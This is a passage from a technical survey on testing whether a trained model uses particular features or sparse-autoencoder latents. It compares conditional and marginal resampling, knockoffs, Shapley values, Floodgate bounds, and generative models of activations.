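| The model uses the latent | Changing the latent alone can change the model's answer | Ablation |

Whether an experimental result is an error can depend on the claim it is used to support. In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) trained neural networks on 300 observations of 100 features in correlated blocks. They shuffled one feature at a time and tested whether the networks predicted the label less well. As the correlations rose, the test flagged irrelevant features more often than its 5% level allows. Shuffling only the part of a feature that the others don't predict kept that rate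 at 5%.

Their analysis of the linear case explains why. A fitted model gives an irrelevant feature a little weight and compensates with slightly wrong weights on its correlated neighbours. Shuffling the feature stops these errors from cancelling, and collecting more test data doesn't remove the effect. The feature is therefore a false positive in a search for what predicts the label, but not in a search for what the model uses, because the model did give it weight.

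A positive result in one kind of test is evidence both that a model uses a feature and that the feature carries information about the label that the other features don't. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) compares a fixed model's loss on the real data with its loss after a knockoff replaces one feature. If the model ignores the feature, the two losses are identical. If the label is independent of the feature given the others, the real and knockoff versions have the same joint distribution with the label, so the expected losses are equal. The expected loss can therefore be lower with the real feature only if both claims are true. However, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes that a score of zero on a measure of this kind generally doesn't establish conditional independence.

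### What a rejection establishes

When the response is the model's own output, there is a simple link between conditional independence and use. Suppose a deterministic model $f$ ignores feature $j$, so that $f(X) = g(X_{-j})$ for some function $g$. Once we fix $X_{-j}$, the output is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything:

$$f(X) \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}.$$

Every unused feature is therefore a null feature. If a procedure keeps the expected share of null features on its list at or below 10%, the expected share of unused features is also at most 10%. This holds even if the model chooses its next word at random, as long as the random numbers are independent of the features.

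The proof requires the response to be the model's output itself. It doesn't cover answers that a researcher has marked right or wrong, as in the earlier examples with GPT-2 small, because a mark also depends on the correct answer. For example, a classifier that calls every review positive uses no features, but it is right exactly when the review is positive, so any latent that carries sentiment will predict whether its answer is marked right.

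The proof also requires $X_{-j}$ to contain all the model's other inputs at that point in the computation. If the output is $X_1$ and a researcher tests a close copy, $X_2$, without conditioning on $X_1$, the test will correctly reject independence even though the model doesn't use $X_2$. The latents of one sparse autoencoder at one word position don't meet this requirement, because later layers also receive the part of the activation that the autoencoder didn't reconstruct and use activations from other positions. A conditional test on those latents alone can therefore select a latent that the model doesn't use, even with perfect conditional draws.

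### Used features that are null

A feature that the model uses can also be null. The null hypothesis is true whenever the output doesn't vary over the values that feature $j$ can take given the others. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal and the model returns $X_1$, then $X_2$ determines the output, so $X_1$ is null. Burns and colleagues argue that the null hypothesis is always false, but they assume that a feature can still vary once the others are fixed.

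The feature may also vary without reaching the values that affect the model's output. Suppose a feature changes the model's answer only when its activation exceeds 10, but its activation never exceeds 6 in the dataset. Neither a conditional test nor marginal resampling from the same dataset can detect that mechanism. A researcher would have to set the activation above 10 by hand.

Conditioning on too much causes a similar problem. If the conditioning set includes later components that carry all of an earlier head's effect on the output, the earlier head will be null even though the model uses it. Including these components can't turn an unused head into a false discovery. A rejection in a conditional test on outputs can therefore support the claim that a model uses a component, but a failure to reject is not evidence that the model doesn't use it.

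### Two nearly identical features

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal variables with correlation 0.99, and a model returns $X_1$. How much does its output change when a researcher replaces $X_1$?

Under marginal resampling, the replacement $X_1'$ is independent of $X_1$, so the expected squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}[(X_1' - X_1)^2] = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

With a constant $a$, it is $\mathbb{E}[(a - X_1)^2] = a^2 + 1$. This is smallest at $a = 0$, so mean ablation and optimal ablation both use this value and give 1.

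Conditional resampling draws the replacement from the distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$, which is normal with mean $0.99X_2$ and variance $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$. The real value and the replacement are independent draws from this distribution, so the expected squared change is $2 \times 0.0199 \approx 0.04$.

Consider a second model that returns $X_1 - X_2$. Replacing $X_1$ changes its output by the same amounts as before, because $X_2$ is held fixed. But the output varies far less, with a variance of $1 + 1 - 2(0.99) = 0.02$.

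| Replacement for $X_1$ | Expected squared change | Relative to the variance of $X_1$ | Relative to the variance of $X_1 - X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draw | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Mean or optimal constant | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Conditional draw | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 |

The case for ablation is strong for the first model. The output is $X_1$ and nothing else, yet conditional resampling gives $X_1$ a score of 0.04, which makes the only feature the model reads look unimportant. That score correctly measures the information $X_1$ adds for someone who already knows $X_2$. Under the definition of use in the table of claims, however, the model uses $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$, and replacing $X_2$ by any method gives a score of exactly zero.

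The second model supports the case for conditional resampling. The standard deviation of its outputs is 0.14 on real inputs and 1.41 after marginal resampling. Most of the altered inputs combine values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ that practically never occur together. A defender of conditional resampling would say that the score of 2 mostly describes the model's behaviour on such inputs. Optimal ablation only halves the score. Li and Janson designed it to minimise the harm from misleading replacement values, but here no constant can match $X_2$, which varies from input to input.

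$X_1$ still looks important in this model under conditional resampling. Replacing the whole output with an independent draw would give a ratio of 2. Given $X_2$, $X_1$ accounts for 99.5% of the output's variance.

Marginal and conditional resampling disagree most when the two features are exact copies. The models $X_1$, $X_2$ and $100X_1 - 99X_2$ then give identical outputs on every real input. Marginal resampling of $X_1$ gives them scores of 2, 0 and 20,000, while conditional resampling gives all three zero. We need the distinction that marginal resampling makes if we want to know how a network computes its answers or what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who only wants to explain the outputs on this dataset doesn't need it, and could reasonably consider the 20,000 an artefact.

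### The same dispute over Shapley values

Researchers have argued about this choice for years in connection with Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing a feature over all the subsets of features that might already be known. To compute them, a researcher has to define the model's expected output when it knows only the features in a set $S$. There are two main candidates:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})].$$

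The conditional version draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, while the marginal version draws them from their joint distribution, ignoring the known ones.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish an object's real attributes from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Age and income may be related in the world, but a researcher can enter any age without changing the income entered. The inputs cause the output, and setting some of them leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. This gives $v_{\text{marg}}$ regardless of the causal relations among the real attributes.

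Their example is a model that returns $x_1$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal and are each 0 or 1 with probability one half. For the input $(1, 1)$, the conditional Shapley value of the unused feature is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - \tfrac12) + (1 - 1)\big] = \tfrac14.$$

Learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, while learning it after $x_1$ does not change the expected output. The marginal version gives $\phi_2 = 0$.

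The proof that an unused feature is always null applies only when the conditioning set contains all the other inputs, so this result does not contradict it. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the term that conditions on $x_1$ is zero, and all the credit for $x_2$ comes from the term that leaves $x_1$ out. Similarly, among the tests that Teneggi and colleagues matched to individual Shapley terms, a test that uses conditional draws and keeps only a few features fixed can reject its null hypothesis for a feature that the model ignores.

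In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a lasso regression to data on diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. Such a result could convince a fairness auditor that a model relies on a feature it doesn't use.

They also found a practical weakness in estimating conditional expectations from the training examples that match the known features. If a feature is continuous, usually no other example has the same value. Learning any one feature then identifies the example, so all the features get equal credit, however the model works. Averaging over nearby examples helps, but the results depend on how close those examples must be. Activations rarely repeat exactly either, so the same estimator would fail on them.

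The case against marginal draws is that they make the model extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that includes sex makes a model give predictions for pregnant men. In their simulations, a linear formula generated the response from ten features, five of which had equal coefficients. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to rely on them more than on the other three. The correlated pair also often ranked above a feature with a 20% larger coefficient. Linear models, which extrapolate in a straight line, kept the correct order.

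Hooker and Mentch showed the cause in a smaller experiment. They trained random forests on a response that depended only on $x_1$, with $x_2$ strongly correlated with $x_1$. Where there was data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, they depended on both, because each tree's prediction came from whichever populated region its splits happened to reach. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many inputs into those corners, so $x_2$ looks important.

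Hooker and Mentch call this misleading, and they are right if the goal is to learn how the response depends on the features. It is less clearly misleading about the forests, whose predictions do change with $x_2$ in the corners. Whether that counts as using $x_2$ depends on whether the forests' behaviour in the corners matters.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, concluded that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. Their first example is a bank that has to explain its loan decisions. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to the average one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is weak evidence because the test guaranteed that the marginal ranking would do better. In a linear model, a feature's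 marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature is set to its mean.

In their second example, the goal was to find which of 1,000 genes affect a simulated drug response. A lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so it sometimes misses the gene that matters. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes that affect the response. Giving credit to unused features can also help detect bias, since a model may use other features as a stand-in for a sensitive one that its designers left out.

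Chen and colleagues consider the marginal version best for most work aimed at explaining a model itself. By that criterion, it is also the natural choice for finding which components a network uses, although their examples concern input features and linear models.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers haven't settled on one definition of Shapley values. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, call the marginal definition the more widely used. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard and omits the marginal one. Other proposals fit neither definition, such as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which uses knowledge of how the features affect one another to divide each feature's total effect into direct and indirect parts.

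The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the choice as part of what an attribution means and asks researchers to report it. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent. Reporting the choice is sensible in ablation studies too, because readers can't clearly interpret a component's score without knowing what replaced its value.

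The marginal version has its own weakness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model that clearly depends on a feature but gives it a marginal Shapley value of zero on every real input. The data lie on a ring, and they chose the model's outputs off the ring so that the feature's positive and negative contributions cancel wherever there is data. They also proved that this cannot happen if the values are computed on artificial inputs made by shuffling each column of the data separately. Safely concluding that a feature is unused therefore requires the unrealistic inputs that critics of shuffling want to avoid.

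Squared changes can't cancel in this way. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) relates marginal and conditional resampling to older measures from the study of computer simulations. For a perfect predictor and squared loss, the increase in loss from replacing a feature is the expected squared change in output. With marginal draws, this increase is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. With conditional draws, it is twice the feature's total index, which is the variance that remains once all the other features are fixed. Borgonovo and colleagues prefer the conditional measure because it avoids extrapolation, but their result shows that the marginal measure is the better guide to whether a model uses a feature at all.

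### Null hypotheses that are almost always false

A more serious objection applies to significance tests on both sides. Almost every component of a trained network has some effect on the output, however small, and researchers can run the network as often as they need to detect it. If the output were $X_1 + 0.001X_3$, replacing $X_3$ once and comparing the two outputs at full precision would prove, without a p-value, that the model uses $X_3$.

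Controlling the false discovery rate then says very little, because even a list of every component would contain almost no false discoveries.

When a test conditions on all of a dense network's other inputs, its guarantee concerns a null hypothesis that is almost always false. Conditioning on fewer variables, as Teneggi and Sulam did with 20 concepts, gives a more meaningful null hypothesis, one that can be true. But a rejection then no longer implies that the model uses the feature, because the conditioning set leaves out some of the model's other inputs.

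A better answer is to test whether an effect exceeds a stated size. Let $\theta_j$ be the expected squared change in output when the researcher replaces component $j$, and choose a threshold $\delta$ before looking at the results. The null hypothesis becomes

$$H_j^\delta:\quad \theta_j \le \delta.$$

Suppose that replacing a latent on 1,000 independent prompts gives an average squared change of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is $0.2/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.0063$, so an approximate 95% lower confidence bound is

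$$0.05 - 1.645 \times 0.0063 \approx 0.040.$$

With $\delta = 0.03$, the test rejects the null hypothesis with a p-value of about 0.0008. Running more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make a trivial effect look large. If the true effect is 0.001, the bound will settle near 0.001.

The researcher can apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these p-values if they meet its usual conditions on dependence. A false discovery is then a reported component whose effect is no larger than $\delta$, which is much closer to what readers want to know. The method works with any replacement, including marginal resampling and ablation with a constant chosen on separate prompts. Kousar and Zia used a similar margin, 0.10 percentage points, in the opposite direction because they wanted to show that an effect was small.

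### Floodgate

Measuring an effect is harder when the researcher can't query the function of interest, for example because the response is a human label. Zhang and Janson (2020) developed a method for this case in *Floodgate*. They argue that measuring the strength of a relationship is more informative than testing whether it exists.

Their measure is the minimum mean squared error gap, the increase in the best achievable prediction error when feature $j$ is no longer available:

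$$\mathcal{I}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-j}])^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

The best possible prediction is $\mu^*(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. The gap equals half the expected squared change in $\mu^*$ between two conditional draws of feature $j$. This equals the total index, which is 0.0199 in the example where the output is $X_1$.

Nobody knows $\mu^*$ when the response is a label, so Zhang and Janson let the researcher substitute any working predictor $\mu$, such as a neural network trained on separate data. They prove that

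$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mu^*(X), \mu(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]}} \;\le\; \mathcal{I},$$

with equality when $\mu = \mu^*$. The reason is that a covariance can't exceed the product of two standard deviations. A poor predictor makes the left-hand side smaller, so it can weaken the conclusion but can't exaggerate the effect. A predictor that ignores feature $j$, for example, gives zero.

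The researcher can estimate the left-hand side without knowing $\mu^*$. For each observation $i$, they compute

$$R_i = Y_i\big(\mu(X_i) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(X_i) \mid X_{i,-j}]\big), \qquad V_i = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(X_i) \mid X_{i,-j}\big),$$

using the conditional distribution of feature $j$, which the method assumes is known. The averages $\bar R$ and $\bar V$ estimate the numerator and the square of the denominator. The lower confidence bound is

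$$L = \frac{\bar R}{\sqrt{\bar V}} - z_\alpha\,\mathrm{SE},$$

where SE is the standard error of the ratio and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the result is negative, the researcher sets $L$ to zero. Under mild conditions, the probability that $L$ is at most $\mathcal{I}$ is at least $1 - \alpha$, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If $L^2$ exceeds a stated size, the researcher can conclude that $\mathcal{I}^2$ does too. When the conditional averages have no simple formula, random draws can replace them, and Zhang and Janson found that two draws per observation did nearly as well as an unlimited number.

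The problem is easier when the response is the network's own output. If the researcher conditions on all the other inputs, $\mu^*$ is the network itself, so they can set $\mu = f$ with no estimation error. Zhang and Janson prove that without further assumptions, no valid upper bound can reliably be closer to $\mathcal{I}^2$ than the amount of noise in the response. A deterministic output has no noise, so researchers can also use an upper bound to show that a component adds little beyond the others.

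Attributing behaviour to many components requires another correction. If a researcher computes a bound for each of 512 latents and reports only the largest bounds, they will be too high more often than the stated 5%. Zhang and Janson suggest choosing the latents on separate data or using an existing adjustment for selected confidence intervals.

Floodgate doesn't resolve the disagreement over redundant features. Its measure uses conditional draws, so $X_1$ gets a gap of only about 0.02 even in a model that returns only $X_1$. Reporting the marginal effect alongside the conditional one would reveal such cases. In a linear model, the conditional effect divided by the marginal one is the share of the feature's variance that remains after the best prediction from the other features, here about 2%. A large marginal effect with a small conditional one would suggest that the model may use a component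 whose information is also available elsewhere. In a nonlinear network, it could instead mean that the marginal draws give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

The conditional effect is also sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. Suppose the researcher believes the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.95 when it is 0.99. The replacements for $X_1$ then have a variance of 0.0975 given $X_2$, instead of 0.0199, and their mean is slightly wrong. The expected squared change is 0.119, about three times the correct value.

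## Whether the conditional distribution of activations can be modelled, and at what cost

In the example with two nearly identical features, getting their correlation slightly wrong tripled the measured effect. Components inside a language model may depend on each other even more strongly. Li and Janson argue in an appendix that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. If so, a conditional draw would barely change the value, and almost any other replacement would give later layers a combination of values that they would otherwise practically never receive.

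They report no measurements, but counting dimensions makes the claim plausible. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small computes 3,072 neurons from a vector of 768 numbers. Before the nonlinearity, each neuron is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, so 768 neurons are generally enough to solve for the vector and calculate the other 2,304 neurons. The nonlinearity hides some information, because strongly negative sums all give values close to zero, but with four times as many neurons as dimensions, enough may remain to recover the vector.

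### Little left to resample

Suppose a feature has variance 1 and the other features explain 99.9% of it. The remaining variance is 0.001, so the feature's conditional standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$, about 3% of the original. If a model's output is this feature, the expected squared change in output is 0.002 under conditional resampling, compared with 2 under marginal resampling. In a regression that includes all the features, detecting a coefficient of a given size takes about 1,000 times as many prompts as it would if the feature were unrelated to the rest.

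Knockoffs have the same difficulty. The normal construction requires $2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S$ to have no negative eigenvalues, so its diagonal entries cannot be negative either:

$$2s_j - s_j^2\,(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj} \ge 0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s_j \le \frac{2}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

Here $s_j$ can be at most 0.002, so the feature's correlation with its own knockoff is at least 0.998. A better sampler wouldn't help, because any valid knockoff of feature $j$ has the same relationship with the other features as the original does, and so must also lie within a few hundredths of the value predicted from them.

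The tests remain valid in this situation, but they have almost no power. Li and Janson respond by dropping the requirement that activations stay in distribution. They require only that the replacement value not introduce misleading information into later layers, since an unusual value does no harm if those layers process it as they would the original.

### What the active latents determine

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are less constrained. If latent $i$ is active, its value gives one linear equation for the activation vector $h$,

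$$w_i^\top h + b_i = z_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. If the latent is zero, we learn only that $w_i^\top h + b_i \le 0$. Knowing $k$ active latents therefore fixes at most $k$ of the $d$ dimensions of $h$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 100$, at least 3,996 dimensions remain open. The other 32,668 latents contribute inequalities, which may narrow the possibilities a great deal but don't usually leave a single vector. About 4,096 latents would have to be active together for the equations alone to determine $h$.

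So a latent can vary even when we know all the others. How much it varies depends on the dictionary, and two latents that encode nearly the same concept will still nearly determine each other.

Autoencoders that keep exactly $k$ latents active on each input are an exception, because the other latents determine whether latent $j$ is active. It must be zero if $k$ of them are active, and active if only $k - 1$ are. Resampling latent $j$ conditional on the others can therefore change its size but cannot switch it on or off. If the model's output depended only on whether latent $j$ was on, the latent would be null in a test that conditioned on all the others.

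### Conditioning on less

Researchers can leave more variation to resample by conditioning on less, but this changes the null hypothesis.

Researchers can test a small set of features, as Teneggi and Sulam did with 20 concepts, but rejecting the null hypothesis then no longer shows that the model uses the feature.

Another is to test groups of related features. For a group $G$, the null hypothesis becomes

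$$Y \perp X_G \mid X_{-G}.$$

If two latents have a correlation of 0.99 and are unrelated to all the others, testing them separately requires each knockoff to be nearly a copy of its original. If they are tested as a group, their knockoffs can be independent of the originals, because $S$ may now contain the covariance between the two latents, and $S = \Sigma$ satisfies the requirement. Rejecting the group's null hypothesis shows that the pair matters, but not which member does. The group is still null if the model ignores all of it and the conditioning set contains all the model's other inputs.

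Grouping neurons helps little, because in the idealised GPT-2 layer any 768 neurons outside the group still determine the ones inside it. A group would need at least 2,305 of the 3,072 neurons before any of them could vary with the neurons outside the group held fixed.

A third option is to condition on a rough summary of the other features. Li and Janson mention work on images in which researchers drew a pixel's value given only the patch around it. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains the risk of the common practice of dividing the conditioning variable into bins. Shoe size may be independent of reading score among children of exactly the same age, but it won't be among all children aged five to seven, because their ages still differ. A test that used this bin would correctly detect a relationship,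 but the researcher wanted to know whether shoe size and reading score are related among children of the same age.

### No valid test without assumptions

The "no free lunch" theorem in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* means that a better test can't remove the need for a model. As Berrett and colleagues state it, when all the variables are continuous, a 5% test that is valid for every distribution satisfying the null hypothesis has no more power than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

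A researcher doesn't need to model the conditional distribution if the conditioning variable has only a few possible values, because they can shuffle the feature among observations that share a value. But with 512 latents, nearly every prompt has its own combination of values, so few observations can be shuffled this way.

### Errors in the CRT's conditional model

Researchers therefore have to estimate the conditional distribution, and Berrett and colleagues worked out how much harm a wrong estimate can do. Let $Q_\star$ be the true distribution of feature $j$ given the others, and $Q$ the estimate that the CRT uses. Write $Q_\star^n$ and $Q^n$ for the corresponding distributions of the whole column of $n$ values. If the null hypothesis is true, then

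$$P(p_j \le \alpha) \le \alpha + \mathbb{E}\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Q_\star^n, Q^n)\big].$$

The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The researcher must choose $Q$ and the test statistic without looking at the feature's values or the responses in the test data. Berrett and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight for the CRT, meaning that with many resamples, some choice of statistic and level inflates the error by nearly the full distance.

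Suppose that the true distribution is normal, and that the estimate has the right variance but a mean that is wrong by $\delta$ conditional standard deviations on every prompt. The KL divergence between the two columns is $n\delta^2/2$. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, gives

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\delta}{2}.$$

With 4,096 prompts, this bound is $64\delta/2 = 32\delta$. To keep the inflation below 0.1, so that a 5% test has a false positive rate of at most 15%, $\delta$ must be at most about 0.003. The exact distance, $2\Phi(32\delta) - 1$, allows 0.004. If a feature's conditional standard deviation is 3% of its total standard deviation, an error of 0.003 conditional standard deviations is about one ten-thousandth of the total standard deviation.

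A linear model could reach this accuracy if it had the right form and enough data. With $k$ parameters and $N$ unlabelled activations, its typical error is about $\sqrt{k/N}$ conditional standard deviations, which is why Berrett and colleagues require $N$ to be much larger than $nk$. For 512 parameters and an error of 0.003, $N$ must be about 52 million. With only 4,096 activations, the typical error would be 0.35 and the bound would be 11, which is too large to rule anything out.

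The bound assumes the worst possible statistic, so real tests may do much better. The distilled CRT's statistic measures how strongly the leftover part of the feature correlates with the leftover part of the response. Errors in the predicted mean shift this statistic by $\sqrt n\,\delta c$ standard deviations, where $c$ is the correlation between those errors and the leftover response. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 4,096 prompts, perfectly correlated errors ($c = 1$) shift the statistic by 3.2 standard deviations, and a 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis 89% of the time. If $c = 0.1$, it does so only 6% of the time. Errors are therefore most harmful when they correlate with the leftover response, as in the earlier example of a latent that bends at the same point as the probability of a positive label. Adding test prompts makes the problem worse, because the shift grows with $\sqrt n$.

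### Permuting instead of redrawing

Berrett and colleagues propose a variant, the conditional permutation test, that tolerates some errors that the CRT doesn't. It rearranges the feature's observed values instead of drawing new ones. An arrangement $\pi$ has probability proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^n q\big(X_{\pi(i)} \mid Z_i\big),$$

where $q$ is the estimated conditional density and $Z_i$ contains the other features on prompt $i$. Arrangements that give each prompt a plausible value are therefore the most likely. To sample them, the algorithm repeatedly pairs up prompts at random and decides whether to swap the two values in each pair.

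Multiplying $q$ by any function of the feature's value alone, or of $Z$ alone, doesn't change these probabilities. The test is therefore still valid if the model is wrong about how common each value is overall, as long as it correctly describes how the other features shift the odds. This should suit sparse latents, since every rearranged column has the same number of zeros as the original. The method's worst-case error is no larger than the CRT's, and its error in simulations was often much smaller.

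The method also has drawbacks. If a latent is active on 5% of prompts, about 90% of random pairs contain two zeros, and swapping them changes nothing. If the other features nearly determine the latent, almost every swap is implausible, so the rearranged column stays close to the original. The researcher must also be able to evaluate $q$, whereas the CRT only requires sampling from it.

### Errors in the knockoffs' distribution

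For knockoffs, the corresponding bound comes from *Robust inference with knockoffs*. It uses a measure of how easily someone who knew the true distribution could tell each original column from its copy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j = \sum_{i=1}^n \log \frac{P_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}{Q_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})},$$

where $P_j$ is the true conditional distribution of feature $j$ and $Q_j$ is the estimate. If the estimate is correct, this is zero. For any $\epsilon \ge 0$, knockoff+ satisfies

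$$\mathrm{FDR} \le q e^{\epsilon} + P\Big(\max_{j \text{ null}} \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j > \epsilon\Big).$$

The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound, which isn't specific to knockoffs. If $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is likely to be large for some feature, there is a selection method that controls the false discovery rate under the assumed distribution but exceeds the target rate under the true one.

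For normal features, $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is below roughly $4\delta\sqrt{n\log m}$ for all $m$ features at once, with probability at least $1 - 1/m$. Here $\delta$ is the largest typical error in a feature's conditional mean, measured in conditional standard deviations. With 4,096 prompts and 512 features, $\epsilon = 0.1$ requires $\delta$ to be about 0.00016. This limit on $\delta$ is about 20 times stricter than the one for a single CRT, partly because it covers all the features and partly because the bound is loose. If it is met, a target false discovery rate of 0.1 guarantees an actual rate of at most 0.112.

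Less data is needed if each feature depends directly on only a few others. If each depends on $s$ others, $N$ must be much larger than $n s \log^2 m$, which is about 1.6 million for $s = 10$. The network in *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* was sparse, so this lower requirement may apply, although the calculation assumes normally distributed features.

Neither bound gives a useful guarantee when copies of sparse latents are drawn from a normal distribution. The knockoff bound requires the true and estimated distributions to allow the same values, but a normal distribution gives exact zeros a probability of zero. The CRT bound is too loose to help because it depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a latent is zero on 95% of prompts, that distance is at least 0.95 for one prompt and essentially 1 for thousands.

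Enkhbayar's false discovery rate may still have been low, because the bounds cover statistics designed to exploit any difference between originals and copies, while a lasso uses only a coarse summary of the data. *Robust inference with knockoffs* extends its result to such cases by replacing $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ with a measure of how well the chosen statistic could distinguish a feature from its copy. *ARK* (2023) and *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) also study approximate knockoffs, and the second gives three conditions under which they control the false discovery rate in large samples even when the feature distribution is wrong. But *Robust inference with knockoffs* points to heavy-tailed features for which matching means and covariances wasn't enough, and latents that are usually zero and occasionally large could well behave the same way.

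### Older samplers

Several samplers do not assume normality. One kind uses hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence of observations that depend on unobserved states, where each state depends only on the one before. Fast knockoff algorithms exist for these models and work well for genetic variants, which lie in order along a chromosome. Hidden Markov models can produce exact zeros, but they assume an ordered sequence, and the latents at one word position have no natural order.

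*Metropolized Knockoff Sampling* (2019) gives an exact method for sampling knockoffs for any distribution with a known density. It goes through the features one at a time, proposes a new value for each, and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the data are with the new value compared with the old one. If it rejects the proposal, the knockoff for that feature equals the original on that prompt. The method uses only ratios of densities, so the normalising constant cancels. With suitable proposals it could handle latents that are often zero, but finding the density is still difficult. A full dictionary has no ordinary density, because its 32,768 latents are functions of only 4,096 numbers.

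Neural networks can learn to generate knockoffs from data. Deep knockoffs train a generator so that chosen statistics stay the same when features are swapped with their knockoffs. Adversarial methods add a second network trained to detect the swaps, and likelihood-based methods first fit an explicit density to the features. All of these methods require training a network for each set of features. A generator with continuous outputs won't produce exact zeros unless it has a separate output for whether each latent is active.

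Adversarial training is also unreliable. *Conditional Diffusion Models Based Conditional Independence Testing* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is often unstable and that inaccurate draws can inflate false positives. The paper instead uses a conditional diffusion model, which learns to generate a plausible value of one feature, given the others, by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. In a simulation with five conditioning variables and 500 training samples, the diffusion model's mean squared error for the conditional median was 0.41, compared with 0.88 for a nearest-neighbour method and about 2.6 for each of two adversarial methods. The nearest-neighbour draws also lacked variety, which is a concern for the similar method that Teneggi and Sulam used.

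Yang and colleagues prove that the expected total variation distance for one observation shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$N^{-\beta/(D + 2\beta)},$$

where $D$ is the total number of variables and $\beta$ describes how smooth the distribution is. With $\beta = 2$ and 20 variables, the exponent is $-1/12$, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data. With 512 variables, it takes $2^{258}$ times as much. This is a worst-case rate, and real activations may have structure that makes them much easier to learn. But for hundreds of latents, the theorem gives no practical assurance. *Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) takes a related approach and also derives a bound for large samples, while describing false positives as a remaining bottleneck for the CRT.

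### Generative models of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed that a generative model can learn activations at a realistic scale. They trained diffusion models on a billion residual stream activations from the middle layers of two Llama models. The diffusion models had between 0.5 and 3.4 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on a single A100 GPU.

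They compared generated and real activations by Fréchet distance,

$$\lVert\mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of each set. For the smaller Llama model, the best distance was 0.53. Two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were 1.99 from the originals. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to models of protein sequences, with 100 to 500 million activations.

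These generators are impressive, but Fréchet distance is weak evidence of whether they would be good enough for a conditional test. It depends only on means and covariances, so a normal distribution with the right mean and covariance would score as well as real activations. It also changes little when the generator makes errors in directions with little variance, and these errors matter most when features nearly determine each other. If the true standard deviation in some direction is 0.03 and the generator's is 0.06, the distance rises by only 0.0009, but a CRT would use draws with four times the correct variance in that direction.

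Further training improves the models slowly. Luo and colleagues found that the gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum halves with each 60-fold increase in computing power. At that rate, reducing the gap tenfold would take about 800,000 times as much computing power.
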